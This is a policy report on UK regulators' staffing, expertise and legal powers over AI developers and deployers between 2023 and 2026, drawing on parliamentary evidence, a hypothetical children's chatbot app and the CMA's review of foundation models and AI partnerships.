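Regulators that wanted specialists had to compete with technology companies for them. Will Hayter of the CMA told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that data scientists and data engineers were among the most sought-after people in the technology job market. The CMA pays civil service salaries and can add allowances for particular skills, which Hayter said it had pushed as far as it could. When an MP asked why it could not match the technology companies, he replied that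 its budget "would have to multiply by 10" and that this would probably not be a responsible use of public money.

Ofcom had more freedom because it sets its own salaries. In the Lords committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 21 November, Yih-Choung Teh, Ofcom's group director for strategy and research, called this an important reason for its success in recruiting. Ofcom still could not match private employers, but it had hired from technology platforms and universities. Dawes, who had spent 30 years in the civil service, thought the extra pay was modest and that a little flexibility made most of the difference. She considered civil service pay uncompetitive for almost anyone with real expertise.

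Witnesses from Ofcom, the CMA and the ICO all said their public purpose helped them recruit. Stephen Almond, an executive director at the ICO, told the Lords that the public sector could not match some companies on salary but could compete "on mission and impact". Dawes believed that the very best machine-learning experts mostly want to build new services, while a somewhat different group cares about safety and public policy and is willing to join a regulator. Ofcom had recently become the online safety regulator, which gave it specific work to offer that second group.

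Judging by Ofcom's numbers, public purpose probably does attract good people, but it is less reliable for keeping them. Hayter acknowledged that staff might leave for bigger salaries, and that some would come for a couple of years to learn new skills before returning to industry. He regarded this movement as healthy, but if a regulator has only one or two specialists, a single resignation can end its ability to examine models at all. Regulators also had a new rival within government, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was recruiting people to evaluate advanced models and could offer them a similar mission.

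A regulator also needs money to hire the people its mission attracts. Anna Boaden, the EHRC's director of policy and human rights, told the same Lords hearing that its budget had not risen in ten years, a cut of about 30% in real terms. She named technical capacity as one of its biggest challenges. The commission's work is as likely as any regulator's to appeal to someone who worries about the effects of AI, so an unappealing mission is unlikely to explain its lack of data scientists.

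Holden suggested cheaper ways to get expertise into the central government team that was to support the regulators, including secondments, placement schemes and advisory committees. The same methods could work at a regulator. A secondee from a developer would know how companies currently build and test models, but would have a conflict of interest when examining their employer's model or a competitor's, so secondments from universities are safer for that work.

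### Confidence and the missing auditors

Senior regulators sounded confident in public in autumn 2023. Computer Weekly headlined its report of the October hearing *UK regulators confident they are ready for AI safety governance*. Dawes said "the short answer is yes" when asked whether Ofcom was equipped to regulate AI, and called its existing staff enough for now. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, believed the ICO was well placed to deal with the new technologies, and Rusu said much the same of the FCA. At the Lords hearing in November, Teh described Ofcom's data science and engineering team as "world class".

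The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported that regulators varied widely in expertise and resources, and that the lack of expertise to conduct technical audits was "a recurring theme". It described Ofcom and the ICO as relatively well resourced, but the MHRA had told the committee that its own capacity was falling further behind demand.

The published support for the finding on audits is thin. The committee's only footnote for it cites written evidence from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, one of the smaller bodies in the survey, although the committee also had letters from all ten regulators. But the regulators' testimony also supports the finding. Rusu told MPs that the FCA does not audit firms' models. Firms provide their own assurances, and the FCA can ask an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", to report where necessary. Ofcom was about to receive its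 first power to audit algorithms, and Dawes said that some of its fellow regulators had been doing such work for longer.

The CMA's position was less settled. Hayley Fletcher, who had led its foundation models review, told a Lords committee in November that the CMA's powers covered the whole chain from developer to consumer. Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, said this seemed inconsistent with the CMA's letter to the committee, which had suggested that it had quite limited ability to interrogate AI when investigating risks. Fletcher replied that competition and consumer law did apply throughout the chain, but that language models were complex to understand and the CMA needed the right information. She said it had the tools it needed so far.

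Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides discussing different questions. Edwards was mostly making a point about law when he told MPs that there was no gap in regulation, because data protection law covers personal data whatever technology a company uses. Dawes likewise said that Ofcom's resources were adequate for its existing remit. Neither claimed that their staff could test a new language model thoroughly and say whether it was safe. On that narrower question, the committee's conclusion is more convincing.

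Dawes and Rusu also argued that good regulation is technology-neutral. A regulator that judges a company by what happens to its customers does not need to know how every system works. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on its 2022 study, agreed that existing regulators often understood the risks in their sectors best. But he warned the Lords that language models could challenge rules based on outcomes, because regulators needed to understand the technology and see enough of how companies had developed it. For instance, a bank's customers may complain about an unfair decision, and neither the bank nor the FCA may be able to tell whether the language model caused it.

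Regulators could leave testing to outside auditors. The Lords committee heard that sector regulators could not practically evaluate every model and use directly, and that it would be undesirable for them to do so. It wanted accredited standards and common auditing methods, which companies could use to check their own systems and regulators could use to investigate them. Dawes also expected that a private market in algorithm audits would have to develop, with proper guidelines and standards.

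In November 2023, standards for an AI audit market were still a long way off. When the Lords asked about an agreed standard for auditing language models, Almond said he did not expect one standard to fit every circumstance, and Teh wanted to know what an audit was meant to achieve before deciding how to standardise it. Boaden deferred to the other regulators. Their caution was sensible, but it meant that a regulator could not simply hire an accredited auditor to supply the expertise it lacked.

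A regulator that relies on outside auditors must still judge their reports. A developer or its auditor could test a model with easy questions, report an excellent score and describe the method accurately. Only a reader who knows how to design such tests would see the problem. Von Knebel argues in a policy brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, that regulators who cannot evaluate claims independently come to depend on the firms they oversee. To avoid this, each UK regulator expected to lead on AI needed a few people who could tell a good test from a poor one, though not all needed a testing laboratory. Several of the ten had nobody whose main job was to judge such tests.

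### Skills after the survey

A few regulators planned to hire more technical staff when they replied to the Lords. If the CMA filled all the posts it described, it would increase its data scientists from nine to 14 and its data engineers from three to six, and gain three AI specialists. Three additional AI specialists would take the MHRA from 1.5 to 4.5. These would be large increases, but the committee's table does not show how many of the recruits would examine companies' models. The financial regulators, which had the most data scientists, planned no change, and the EHRC could not afford the data scientists it wanted.

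In February 2024 the UK government promised regulators money to build expertise and asked the leading ones to publish their plans for AI. A later count comparable to the Lords survey is hard to find, either with those plans or from 2025 and 2026, so headcounts cannot show whether the shortage has eased.

When the Labour government began to plan an AI bill, organisations outside government still thought regulators lacked skills. The Tony Blair Institute brought together people from industry, universities and civil society to write a joint paper. They supported the sector-based approach, but concluded that existing regulators needed "significantly increased funding, AI expertise and powers". They also thought regulators might need some shared capacity, as the Turing Institute had proposed in 2022.

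## Legal powers over AI developers and users

In 2023, UK regulators' powers over AI came mostly from laws that Parliament had written for other purposes, such as protecting personal data, keeping markets competitive, preventing discrimination and making medical devices safe. Whether a regulator could act against an AI company therefore depended on what the company did with its system, and sometimes on where the company was based.

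### The powers of six regulators

The table below lists the main powers of six regulators at the end of 2023. Ofcom's row covers only online safety, which became its responsibility when the Online Safety Act 2023 became law that October. Most of the Act's duties on companies had not yet taken effect.

| Regulator | What brought a company within reach | Information it could demand | Examining a system | Main penalties |
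|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Processing personal data | Answers to questions, by formal notice | Could inspect equipment and watch the company process personal data | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher |
| CMA | Anti-competitive conduct, mergers or unfair treatment of consumers | Documents and information for an investigation or market study | No express power to make a company run a test of its algorithms | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover under competition law; court orders, but no CMA fines, under consumer law |
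| Ofcom | Running a user-to-user, search or pornography service with links to the UK | Information from the service and from others who held it | Could require a test or demonstration and watch it remotely | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher |
| EHRC | Discrimination and other breaches of equality law | Documents and evidence during a formal inquiry or investigation | No specific power | Legal notices and court action, but no fines for discrimination |
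| MHRA | Supplying a medical device | Information about the device and its safety | Could inspect and test the device | Prosecution; could also restrict or suspend sales |
| FCA | Carrying on regulated financial business in the UK | Information and documents from the firms it authorised | Could require a report from a "skilled person" | Unlimited fines; loss of permission to do business |

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had the broadest reach over AI developers. Its powers came from the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the data protection regulation that the UK kept after leaving the European Union. They applied to any developer or deployer that processed personal data, and text collected from the internet to train a language model nearly always contains some. The ICO could order a company to stop processing personal data. A company without a UK office still had to comply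 with these laws if its processing related to offering goods or services to people in the UK or monitoring their behaviour there.

The CMA's strongest powers concerned competition. The Competition Act 1998 let it demand documents once it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and the Enterprise Act 2002 let it study a whole market without suspecting a breach. Its consumer powers were weaker, because it had to ask a court to stop a company from misleading customers about an AI product.

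Ofcom had the most explicit power to examine algorithms. It could issue a notice requiring an online service to demonstrate how its systems worked while Ofcom staff watched in real time. On 21 November 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard that such notices could show what an algorithm did with problematic content, which is often more informative than reading its code. But the power was for enforcing online safety law, and did not entitle Ofcom to test, for example, whether an unreleased model could help with a cyberattack.

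The MHRA's rules came closest to requiring approval before release. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, manufacturers usually needed an independent body to assess a device before they could sell it. In the lowest risk class, which included many software products, manufacturers could mostly declare compliance themselves.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in its report on large language models that enforcement against similar problems could vary considerably between sectors because regulators' penalty powers differ. Suppose a bank and a recruitment agency use the same language model, which unfairly marks down applicants from one ethnic group. If the bank breaks the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly, the FCA can fine it without limit. The EHRC can take the recruitment agency to court but cannot fine it for discriminating.

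### Why the powers attached to uses and data

Medical device law is the clearest example of why regulators had so little power over models themselves. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing a disease. The same language model can therefore be part of a medical device in one company's product but fall outside the MHRA's remit in another's. A developer that offers its model for general purposes and makes no medical claims would not normally count as a device manufacturer.

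Financial law protects the customers of financial firms, and equality law protects people as employees, customers or users of public services. Both identify someone who might suffer harm and an organisation with duties towards them. A frontier model that has just finished training has no customers yet, and nobody can list everything people will use it for.

An advantage of such laws is that Parliament does not have to rewrite them for every new technology. Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom also thought they could influence developers indirectly. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that online services have to assess and reduce risks, and that he expected this duty to affect how developers design frontier models as more services adopt them. For example, a large social media company could tell a developer that it will not buy a model without better safeguards, though a small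 company would have much less influence over its supplier.

Zoë Webster, who directed data and AI at the large telecoms company BT, feared that BT would be accountable for problems in a foundation model without knowing what data the developer had used or how it had tested the model. Microsoft argued, much as DSIT had in the white paper, that developers cannot mitigate the risks of uses they can barely see. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported both views. They are compatible, because a law could give developers and deployers duties over what each can control.

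In 2023, UK regulators had only patchy legal powers over AI developers and users. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, argued that regulators who focus on outcomes can usually examine a technology only when someone sells or uses it. They may then struggle to reach the company best able to fix a problem. Companies could in theory share responsibility by contract, but the institute expected stronger companies to pass legal and financial risk on to smaller ones. It thought this would be especially bad for the UK, whose AI companies are stronger in products and services than in building the underlying models.

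### What no regulator could do

No UK regulator in 2023 had the power to:

- require a developer to register or report a frontier model before training it
- insist on testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release
- approve or stop the training or release of a frontier model on safety grounds
- order a developer to withdraw a model simply because it was dangerous.

Some powers meant for other purposes could have had a similar effect. If a developer was training a model on personal data unlawfully, the ICO could order it to stop using the data, which might halt the training. The MHRA could keep an unsafe medical product off the market. Ministers could block the takeover of an AI company under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. But none of these powers would apply to a developer that handled personal data lawfully, sold no medical product and was not being taken over,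 even if it released a model that helped people build weapons.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found no clear powers to make a company follow government safety recommendations before releasing a model. The minister who gave evidence suggested that a developer who released a very risky model might break an existing rule and be sanctioned. The committee doubted that this would be enough, because no safety benchmarks had legal standing and liability was unclear. It noted that the Health and Safety Executive and some other bodies could deal with dangerous products, but that their powers did not seem designed for the scale of language models or the number of sectors those models affect.

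A power to act only after release would also have limits. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and no recall can recover every copy. Authorities might at best order websites to stop hosting the model, and the committee saw few options for doing even that. For such models, powers available before release matter most.

### A children's app built on a foreign model

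At the November 2023 hearing, Baroness Harding asked four regulators who would be liable if a model in a children's app caused harm. In a similar hypothetical case, a British company sells a homework app for children with a chatbot based on a large language model, which the company rents from an American developer. The chatbot encourages an unhappy child to harm herself, and the company has also been storing the children's conversations.

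Teh, speaking for Ofcom, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the regulator would focus mainly on the service that people use. When Harding concluded that the app's developer would be liable, Teh neither agreed nor disagreed directly. He said that the Online Safety Act's parts on user-to-user services and pornography determined where Ofcom would focus. Asked whether the model's developer would have any liability, he said that it depended on the service and its relationship with the consumer.

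Harding's conclusion was too simple. The Act defines a user-to-user service as one where people can encounter content that other users have created or shared. It therefore covers the homework app if children can share the chatbot's stories with one another. If each child only talks privately to the chatbot, the app may fall outside the Act, unless it also works as a search engine or publishes pornography. Ofcom might then have no power over the reply that encouraged self-harm, although the Act was supposed to keep such content from children.

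If the Act covers the app, Ofcom could act against the British company once the duties took effect. It could also demand relevant information from the American developer, because its information powers extend to others who hold what it needs. This does not require the developer to make the model safe, though it would have such duties if it ran a service that the Act covered. Teh said that a developer whose model was built into a service might also have to assess risks, but he expected difficult borderline cases.

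The ICO's position was clearer. Stephen Almond of the ICO explained that data protection law places responsibility on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The British company decides to store the children's conversations, so the ICO could investigate it, order changes and impose a fine. Data protection law would apply much less to the harmful reply.

The American developer would be responsible for personal data it collected to train the model. If it kept the children's messages and trained another model on them, it would probably be responsible for that too. Almond acknowledged that assigning responsibility was not straightforward, especially when an app company asks a developer to fine-tune a model and both influence the result. He promised clearer guidance. A developer based abroad that sold only to businesses might also argue that UK law did not apply to its training,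 because it offered nothing to the British public.

The CMA could act against the British company if the company had told parents the app was safe while knowing it was not. It could act against the developer if the developer had also misled consumers or broken competition law. Hayley Fletcher of the CMA said that much would depend on whether the app company had used the model off the shelf or adapted it with its own data. She called the question of who is accountable "complex and open".

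The EHRC could investigate the app company as a service provider if the chatbot gave worse help to children who write in a particular dialect and most of those children belonged to one ethnic group. Anna Boaden told the Lords that the commission's remit covered the whole supply chain, but that a developer abroad raised questions of jurisdiction. When Harding asked about holding developers responsible for bias that arises in training, Boaden said the commission did not regard its powers as insufficient, but that they were untested. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee later said that the EHRC might have to seek information about the model through the company providing the service, and that it was unclear how well this would work.

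The MHRA would become involved only if the company marketed the app for something like treating anxiety. The FCA would have a role only if the app offered a regulated financial service, such as a savings account.

In this example, several regulators might act against the British company, but only the ICO has a fairly firm basis for acting against the American developer, and only over personal data. None of them clearly has the power to order the developer to correct the training that made the model likely to encourage self-harm. The app company could add filters or change supplier, but every other app using the model would still have the problem.

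### Investigating a model and proving harm

Fletcher told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the CMA's powers covered the whole supply chain. Baroness Stowell saw an inconsistency between this evidence and the CMA's letter, which suggested that it had a limited ability to interrogate AI, particularly through tests of algorithms. The explanation is probably that a regulator can have authority over a company and still be unable to find out what its model does.

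Fletcher's clarification was mainly about which companies the law covered. She accepted that investigations faced "some limitations" in getting the right information about complex models. Stowell invited her to follow up in writing, but UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications includes no later letter from the CMA.

In 2023, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could investigate a model developer and demand its internal documents, including the results of tests it had already done. But if the developer had never tested whether its model steered shoppers towards its own products, there might be no results to hand over, and the CMA had no express power to order the test.

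Individuals have even less access to evidence. Boaden told the Lords that end users had to prove discrimination, which was particularly difficult when several companies had contributed to a system that even its developers did not fully understand. The Equality Act 2010 makes this somewhat easier. Once the claimant proves facts from which a court could conclude that discrimination took place, the organisation must show that it did not discriminate.

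The first step is still hard with AI. For example, a rejected job applicant knows that she did not get an interview, but she does not know how the system scored other candidates. She may not even know that the employer used AI. She would probably need data from the employer, who might in turn need information from the model's developer. An organisation with more expertise could help by bringing a test case, and the EHRC has the power to do so. But Boaden expected AI litigation to cost far more than the commission could afford.

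### Sectors with weak or no coverage

Some uses of AI had no obvious regulator at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute described large parts of the economy as unregulated or only partly regulated, including:

- recruitment and employment, which no regulator monitors comprehensively, even within regulated industries
- education and policing, which a patchwork of bodies oversees
- central government work such as paying benefits and detecting tax fraud
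- private businesses such as shops, which have no regulator for their sector.

General laws still applied in these areas. A shop had to comply with data protection and equality law, for instance, but nobody was responsible for making sure it followed the white paper's five principles. Existing sector regulators also had different powers. The institute pointed out that education regulators could not make organisations publish particular data or provide it to the people who used their services.

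The institute commissioned AWO, a law firm, to study how well people would be protected in three scenarios. In the first, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. In the second, a lender analyses biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's face, voice or body, as part of a mortgage application. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a chatbot built on a foundation model to advise people claiming benefits. AWO's lawyers reached these conclusions:

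| Question | Managing shifts | Assessing a mortgage | Advising on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong are the legal requirements before use? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the individual discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
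| Would it be practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The mortgage applicant had the best protection because the FCA concentrates on one sector and has strong powers, and the Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints for free. But the applicant would struggle to find out how the system had reached its decision. The worker would have to rely on the ICO and the EHRC to prevent harm, and then on a court or employment tribunal to put it right. The benefits claimant could use the DWP's own complaints scheme and then go to an ombudsman, but the only regulator that could prevent the harm was the ICO, which took a light-touch approach to public bodies.

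AWO concluded that it was unrealistic to expect the ICO and EHRC to enforce the law fully enough to reliably protect people from AI. It blamed insufficient powers, resources and information, but also wrote that the two regulators "have not always made full use of the powers they have", a problem that stronger laws alone would not solve.

The study covered only three scenarios, which the institute had chosen, and its ratings are the judgement of one law firm. AWO also assumed that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have weakened some protections, so the study does not describe the law exactly as it stood in July 2023. But its main finding about the EHRC agrees with what Boaden told the Lords four months later about the commission's money and expertise.

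Almond took a more favourable view of the law at the same hearing. He said the ICO could act across "the entirety of the value chain" (the supply chain from the developer to the final user) wherever companies processed personal data. It could tackle bias in a model at the developer, before the bias spread to other companies' products, or focus on how those companies used the model. The ICO would have to choose where it could do most good.

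Almond described the ICO's legal powers, while AWO estimated how often the ICO would use them. A person in AWO's benefits scenario may have good data protection rights and still suffer harm if the ICO is busy with other work. Data protection law also does not cover everything a model can do. For example, instructions for making a weapon may contain no personal data. Almond accepted that there would be gaps that regulators could not close with their existing powers, and said that they should report these to the government.

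The Royal Academy of Engineering similarly told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that no regulator was directly responsible for several problems common to language models in every sector, including inaccurate answers and the difficulty of interpreting how a model works. A bank regulator might care about wrong answers from a bank's chatbot, and a medical regulator about wrong diagnoses, but neither had a general duty to make models more accurate.

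### Proposals for standard powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended in July 2023 that the government consider giving regulators a common set of powers over AI, including powers to demand information and to act against developers before any harm occurred. Regulators could get access to the code and data behind a system, and companies might have to notify them when developing higher-risk systems. The institute also wanted reporting requirements for developers of foundation models.

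In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for "standardised powers" for the main regulators that would lead on AI. It said they should be able to gather information about AI processes and carry out technical, empirical and governance audits. An empirical audit measures what a system does, for example by comparing the answers it gives to similar people, and a governance audit checks whether the company has managed the risks properly.

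The committee also wanted penalties strong enough to deter serious wrongdoing. This would have helped in cases such as the CMA's, where a regulator had authority over a company but limited means of testing its model. It would also have made companies less likely to face close scrutiny in one sector and almost none in another for the same problem.

Standard powers would not necessarily have given every regulator access to developers. If the EHRC could audit only employers and service providers, it would have to obtain information about an American model through one of the developer's customers. The new powers would have to cover suppliers explicitly. They would also need rules to protect trade secrets and avoid repeated audits, because a dozen regulators might otherwise demand access to the same model.

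The committee proposed compulsory safety tests for the most dangerous models, which it termed "high-risk high-impact", with powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a release, recall a model or order websites to take it down if there was a credible threat to public safety. It acknowledged that defining these models would be difficult, because their capabilities mattered most but were harder to measure than their size, their cost or the computing power used in training. It nevertheless opposed extensive legislation aimed solely at language models, on the grounds that the technology was too new.

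The government agreed with much of the diagnosis. In her April reply, Donelan (2024) wrote that the scope of existing laws and regulatory powers could make it hard to hold developers to account for some risks their models created. She said businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks they could not fully understand or reduce, and that this might be discouraging companies from adopting AI as well as leaving the risks in place. The early findings behind these statements support the Ada Lovelace Institute's account more than the ICO's.

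Donelan did not accept the proposal for standard powers. She promised that the government would work with regulators to review gaps in their powers and remits, and would publish an update by the end of 2024 on possible new responsibilities for developers of highly capable models. The committee had asked for the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform, to review liability, but Donelan said only that the government was engaging legal experts to do so.

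Ministers had also asked regulators to explain their plans. In a letter to the CMA, the UK Government asked for an account of how regulators proposed "to use their powers" in response to AI, but left its form and content to the CMA as an independent body. The UK Government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists 13 regulators that published updates, including all six in the table of powers above. Regulators could use these updates to describe gaps in their powers, but only the government could propose a law to fill them.

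### Powers added or changed by 2026

The CMA gained the most power. In January 2024 the UK Government said the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill would provide "new, more effective tools" for dealing with powerful technology companies, and Parliament passed it that May. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to designate a very large company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. It can also require such a company to perform a test or demonstration, which partly fills the gap that Stowell had raised. But it can use this power only for the digital markets regime, and many AI developers do not have strategic market status.

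Since April 2025, the same Act has allowed the CMA to decide for itself whether a company has broken certain consumer laws, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the children's app example, the CMA would no longer have to go to court before fining the company for misleading parents about safety.

Ofcom's online safety powers became usable in practice as companies' duties took effect. Services had to start protecting users from illegal content in March 2025 and children from other harmful content in July 2025. These duties did not make every private chatbot conversation a user-to-user service, so the homework app could still fall outside them.

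The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill that had worried the Ada Lovelace Institute failed when Parliament closed for the 2024 election. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, provides for the ICO to demand specific documents, require a company to commission an expert report and compel people to attend interviews, all of which could help it investigate a model. But the Act also relaxes the restrictions on decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, provided that companies offer safeguards such as a way to contest the decision. The institute had criticised the earlier bill for a similar change.

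The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave financial regulators a possible way to regulate suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system. The regulators can then set rules for that company directly, under a detailed regime that took effect in January 2025. A model developer could be designated if enough banks depended on its services. The developer of a dangerous model that banks did not rely on would not qualify, because the test is financial stability.

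These changes strengthened individual regulators for their existing purposes but did not create the common audit powers that the Lords had wanted. None of these Acts lets the EHRC fine a company for discrimination or lets any regulator approve or stop the release of a frontier model on safety grounds.

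## What regulators did about foundation models in 2023

In 2023, UK regulators issued guidance on foundation models and reviewed the market for them. The ICO also threatened to stop Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, from offering a chatbot in the UK. The table lists the main actions and whether each applied to a model's developer.

| Regulator | Action | Type | Time taken | Reached a developer? |
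|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA | Statement on language models, 3 March 2023 | Guidance | A single post | Only developers that make medical claims |
| ICO | Eight questions on generative AI, 3 April 2023 | Guidance | A single post | Addressed to developers, who did not have to reply |
| CMA | Review of foundation models, May to September 2023 | Market review | Four and a half months | Yes, as sources of evidence |
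| Bank of England, PRA and FCA | Feedback statement on AI, 26 October 2023 | Summary of consultation responses | About a year | No |
| ICO | Snap's My AI chatbot, June 2023 to May 2024 | Enforcement | 11 months | No, only the deployer |

### Guidance on health, personal data and finance

The MHRA acted first, publishing a blog post on 3 March 2023, nearly four weeks before the white paper, to confirm that the usual test of medical purpose applied to language models. A company selling a chatbot that suggests diagnoses would therefore have to follow the medical device rules, but OpenAI would not have to follow them for ChatGPT, even though patients could describe the same symptoms to it.

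The MHRA's post clarified the position of medical software companies quickly and at little cost. But it could not extend the device rules to the general-purpose chatbots that patients were most likely to try. The MHRA's next step, in 2024, was AI Airlock, a sandbox that also worked with makers of medical products.

Stephen Almond of the ICO published his eight questions on 3 April 2023, five days after the white paper. He asked developers and users of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to consider:

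- what legal basis they had for processing personal data
- whether they were responsible for deciding how to use the data, shared that responsibility or acted on another organisation's behalf
- whether they had assessed the risks to people's data
- how they would tell people about the processing
- how they would deal with security risks
- how they would avoid processing more data than necessary
- how they would respond when people exercised their rights, such as asking for a copy of their data
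- whether they would use the system to make decisions without human involvement.

Data protection law already required organisations to deal with all these points, which is partly why the ICO could publish so soon. The ICO took much longer to explain how developers should answer. It consulted during 2024 on how the law applied to generative AI and published its conclusions that December, 20 months after Almond had asked developers what their legal basis was. It said that developers who collect personal data from the web to train models would normally have only one possible legal basis, "legitimate interests", and would have to show that people's rights did not outweigh those interests.

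The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published a discussion paper on AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and took responses until February 2023. On 26 October 2023 they published a feedback statement summarising the 54 responses. Respondents generally did not want a new legal definition of AI for financial services, but many wanted more guidance on models and data that firms obtain from other companies, as a bank would if it used an OpenAI model.

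The feedback statement contained no policy proposals. The regulators still supervised AI in finance through existing rules for banks and insurers, but after a year they had mainly learned what firms wanted from them. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for waiting to see how AI developed, and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

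### The CMA's review of foundation models

The CMA had identified foundation models as an important technology in its 2022 scan of future developments. When it launched its review of them on 4 May 2023, it presented the review partly as a response to the white paper. Its chief executive and chair also described an older worry, that bursts of innovation such as the arrival of the internet and smartphones can leave a few companies with most of the power if nobody protects competition. Will Hayter later told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that traditional tools had not worked well in fast-moving digital markets, and that the CMA wanted to understand the foundation model market while it was still developing.

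The review covered three subjects:

- competition between developers, including whether new companies could get the data, computing power, staff and money to build a model
- the effect of foundation models on other markets, such as search engines and office software
- consumer protection, especially against false or misleading information.

The CMA's work on foundation models was the most substantial by any UK regulator in 2023, but it left out the main safety questions about frontier AI. It excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, and most questions about whether advanced AI would act as its developers intended. It also excluded data protection, online safety, intellectual property, effects on jobs and any detailed study of the chip industry. The CMA said other authorities or the government were better placed to deal with these subjects.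 The ICO was responsible for data protection and Ofcom for online safety, but no regulator was responsible for the dangers of advanced AI.

CMA staff collected evidence by reading research, sending short requests for information, holding meetings and inviting written submissions. They approached AI laboratories, suppliers of data and computing power, customers, investors and academics. The CMA depended on companies' cooperation because it did not open a formal market study, which would have let it compel them to answer. The CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* reports that staff engaged with more than 70 organisations and individuals, including several developers.

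The CMA had planned to report in early September and published on 18 September, 137 days after the launch. That was quick for a subject new to much of the staff, and the CMA managed it by narrowing the scope and using a temporary team.

The CMA found that the market could develop well or badly. Strong competition could bring better products, lower prices and scientific advances. Weak competition could leave a few companies in control, and consumers could face misinformation and fraud. Law firm Norton Rose Fulbright listed five uncertainties that the CMA thought could make it harder for some developers to compete:

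- Developers might need private data that rivals cannot get.
- Models might have to keep growing, which would raise the cost of building them.
- Customers might accept only the most advanced performance.
- Large technology companies might have lasting advantages in money, data and expertise.
- Open-source developers, who let others use and adapt their models, might run into licensing restrictions or lack of funding.

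These uncertainties affect one another. If customers will accept a slightly weaker model at a lower price, a small developer can survive without matching the largest companies' spending on computing power. If customers insist on the best model, and it has to be very large, the small developer probably needs a rich partner.

The CMA also examined whether companies that develop models and sell products based on them might shut out competitors, and whether "feedback effects" would strengthen the leaders. These effects occur when a company uses data from its customers to improve its model, and the better model attracts more customers, who produce more data.

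### Principles without a power to enforce them

The CMA proposed seven principles in its September report:

- Accountability: developers and deployers answer for what their models produce for consumers.
- Access: companies can get the data, computing power and other inputs they need without unnecessary restrictions.
- Diversity: the market keeps a range of business models, both open and closed.
- Choice: businesses can decide how to use foundation models.
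- Flexibility: businesses can switch between models or use several.
- Fair dealing: companies do not behave anti-competitively, for example by forcing customers to buy products together.
- Transparency: consumers and businesses know the risks and limits of what a model produces.

The principles had no legal force, though some overlapped with existing competition and consumer law. At the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2023, the Lord Bishop of Leeds asked Hayley Fletcher how, "beyond wishful thinking", the CMA would stop big companies from concentrating power. Fletcher replied that the principles explained what the CMA expected of businesses and what conditions competition needed. This would help a company that wanted to comply, but it did not address the bishop's concern about companies that would ignore the principles.

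MPs had pressed Hayter on the same point a month earlier. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether the digital markets bill then before Parliament would allow the CMA to put its principles into practice. Hayter thought the bill was in good shape. He said the CMA could use it to turn some principles into requirements for the most powerful companies, and named one gap, in the power to investigate algorithms. Clark accused the CMA of "a kind of sluggishness" for not looking harder for other gaps. This was a little unfair, because the CMA had advised on the proposals behind the bill for years. But he was right that the principles would need the support of legislation.

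After September the CMA held meetings with over 30 interested parties, ran a workshop for 45 people from universities and civil society, and sent staff to speak to developers and others in the United States. Meanwhile, developers released more than 120 new foundation models between September 2023 and March 2024, bringing the known total to over 330, according to a Stanford University count cited in the CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024).

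The CMA's April 2024 report contained the final principles, reduced to six by combining choice and flexibility. The most useful change for oversight of the supply chain was to the accountability principle, under which developers should now give deployers enough accurate information to assess a model. BT had feared it would not get this information. The change was sensible, but developers could still decide how much to disclose.

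### Investigating AI partnerships

By April 2024 the CMA had become more worried about competition. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said, "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." CMA staff had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

A partnership can help a new developer that needs money and computing power, but it can harm competition if the large partner gains influence over a potential rival or better access to its models. The CMA was most concerned about partnerships involving highly capable models in which one side controlled an important input or route to customers. It promised to use its merger powers more, but acknowledged that some partnerships fell outside those powers and that companies might have designed some of them to avoid review.

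The CMA had already started with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, inviting comments in December 2023 after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive. It went on to examine four other partnerships:

| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024: outside the merger rules | Microsoft had not gained enough influence over Mistral |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024: within the rules, but cleared | The deal was unlikely to reduce competition substantially |
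| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside the rules | Anthropic's UK business was too small to qualify |
| Alphabet (Google) and Anthropic | November 2024: outside the rules | Alphabet had not gained enough influence over Anthropic |
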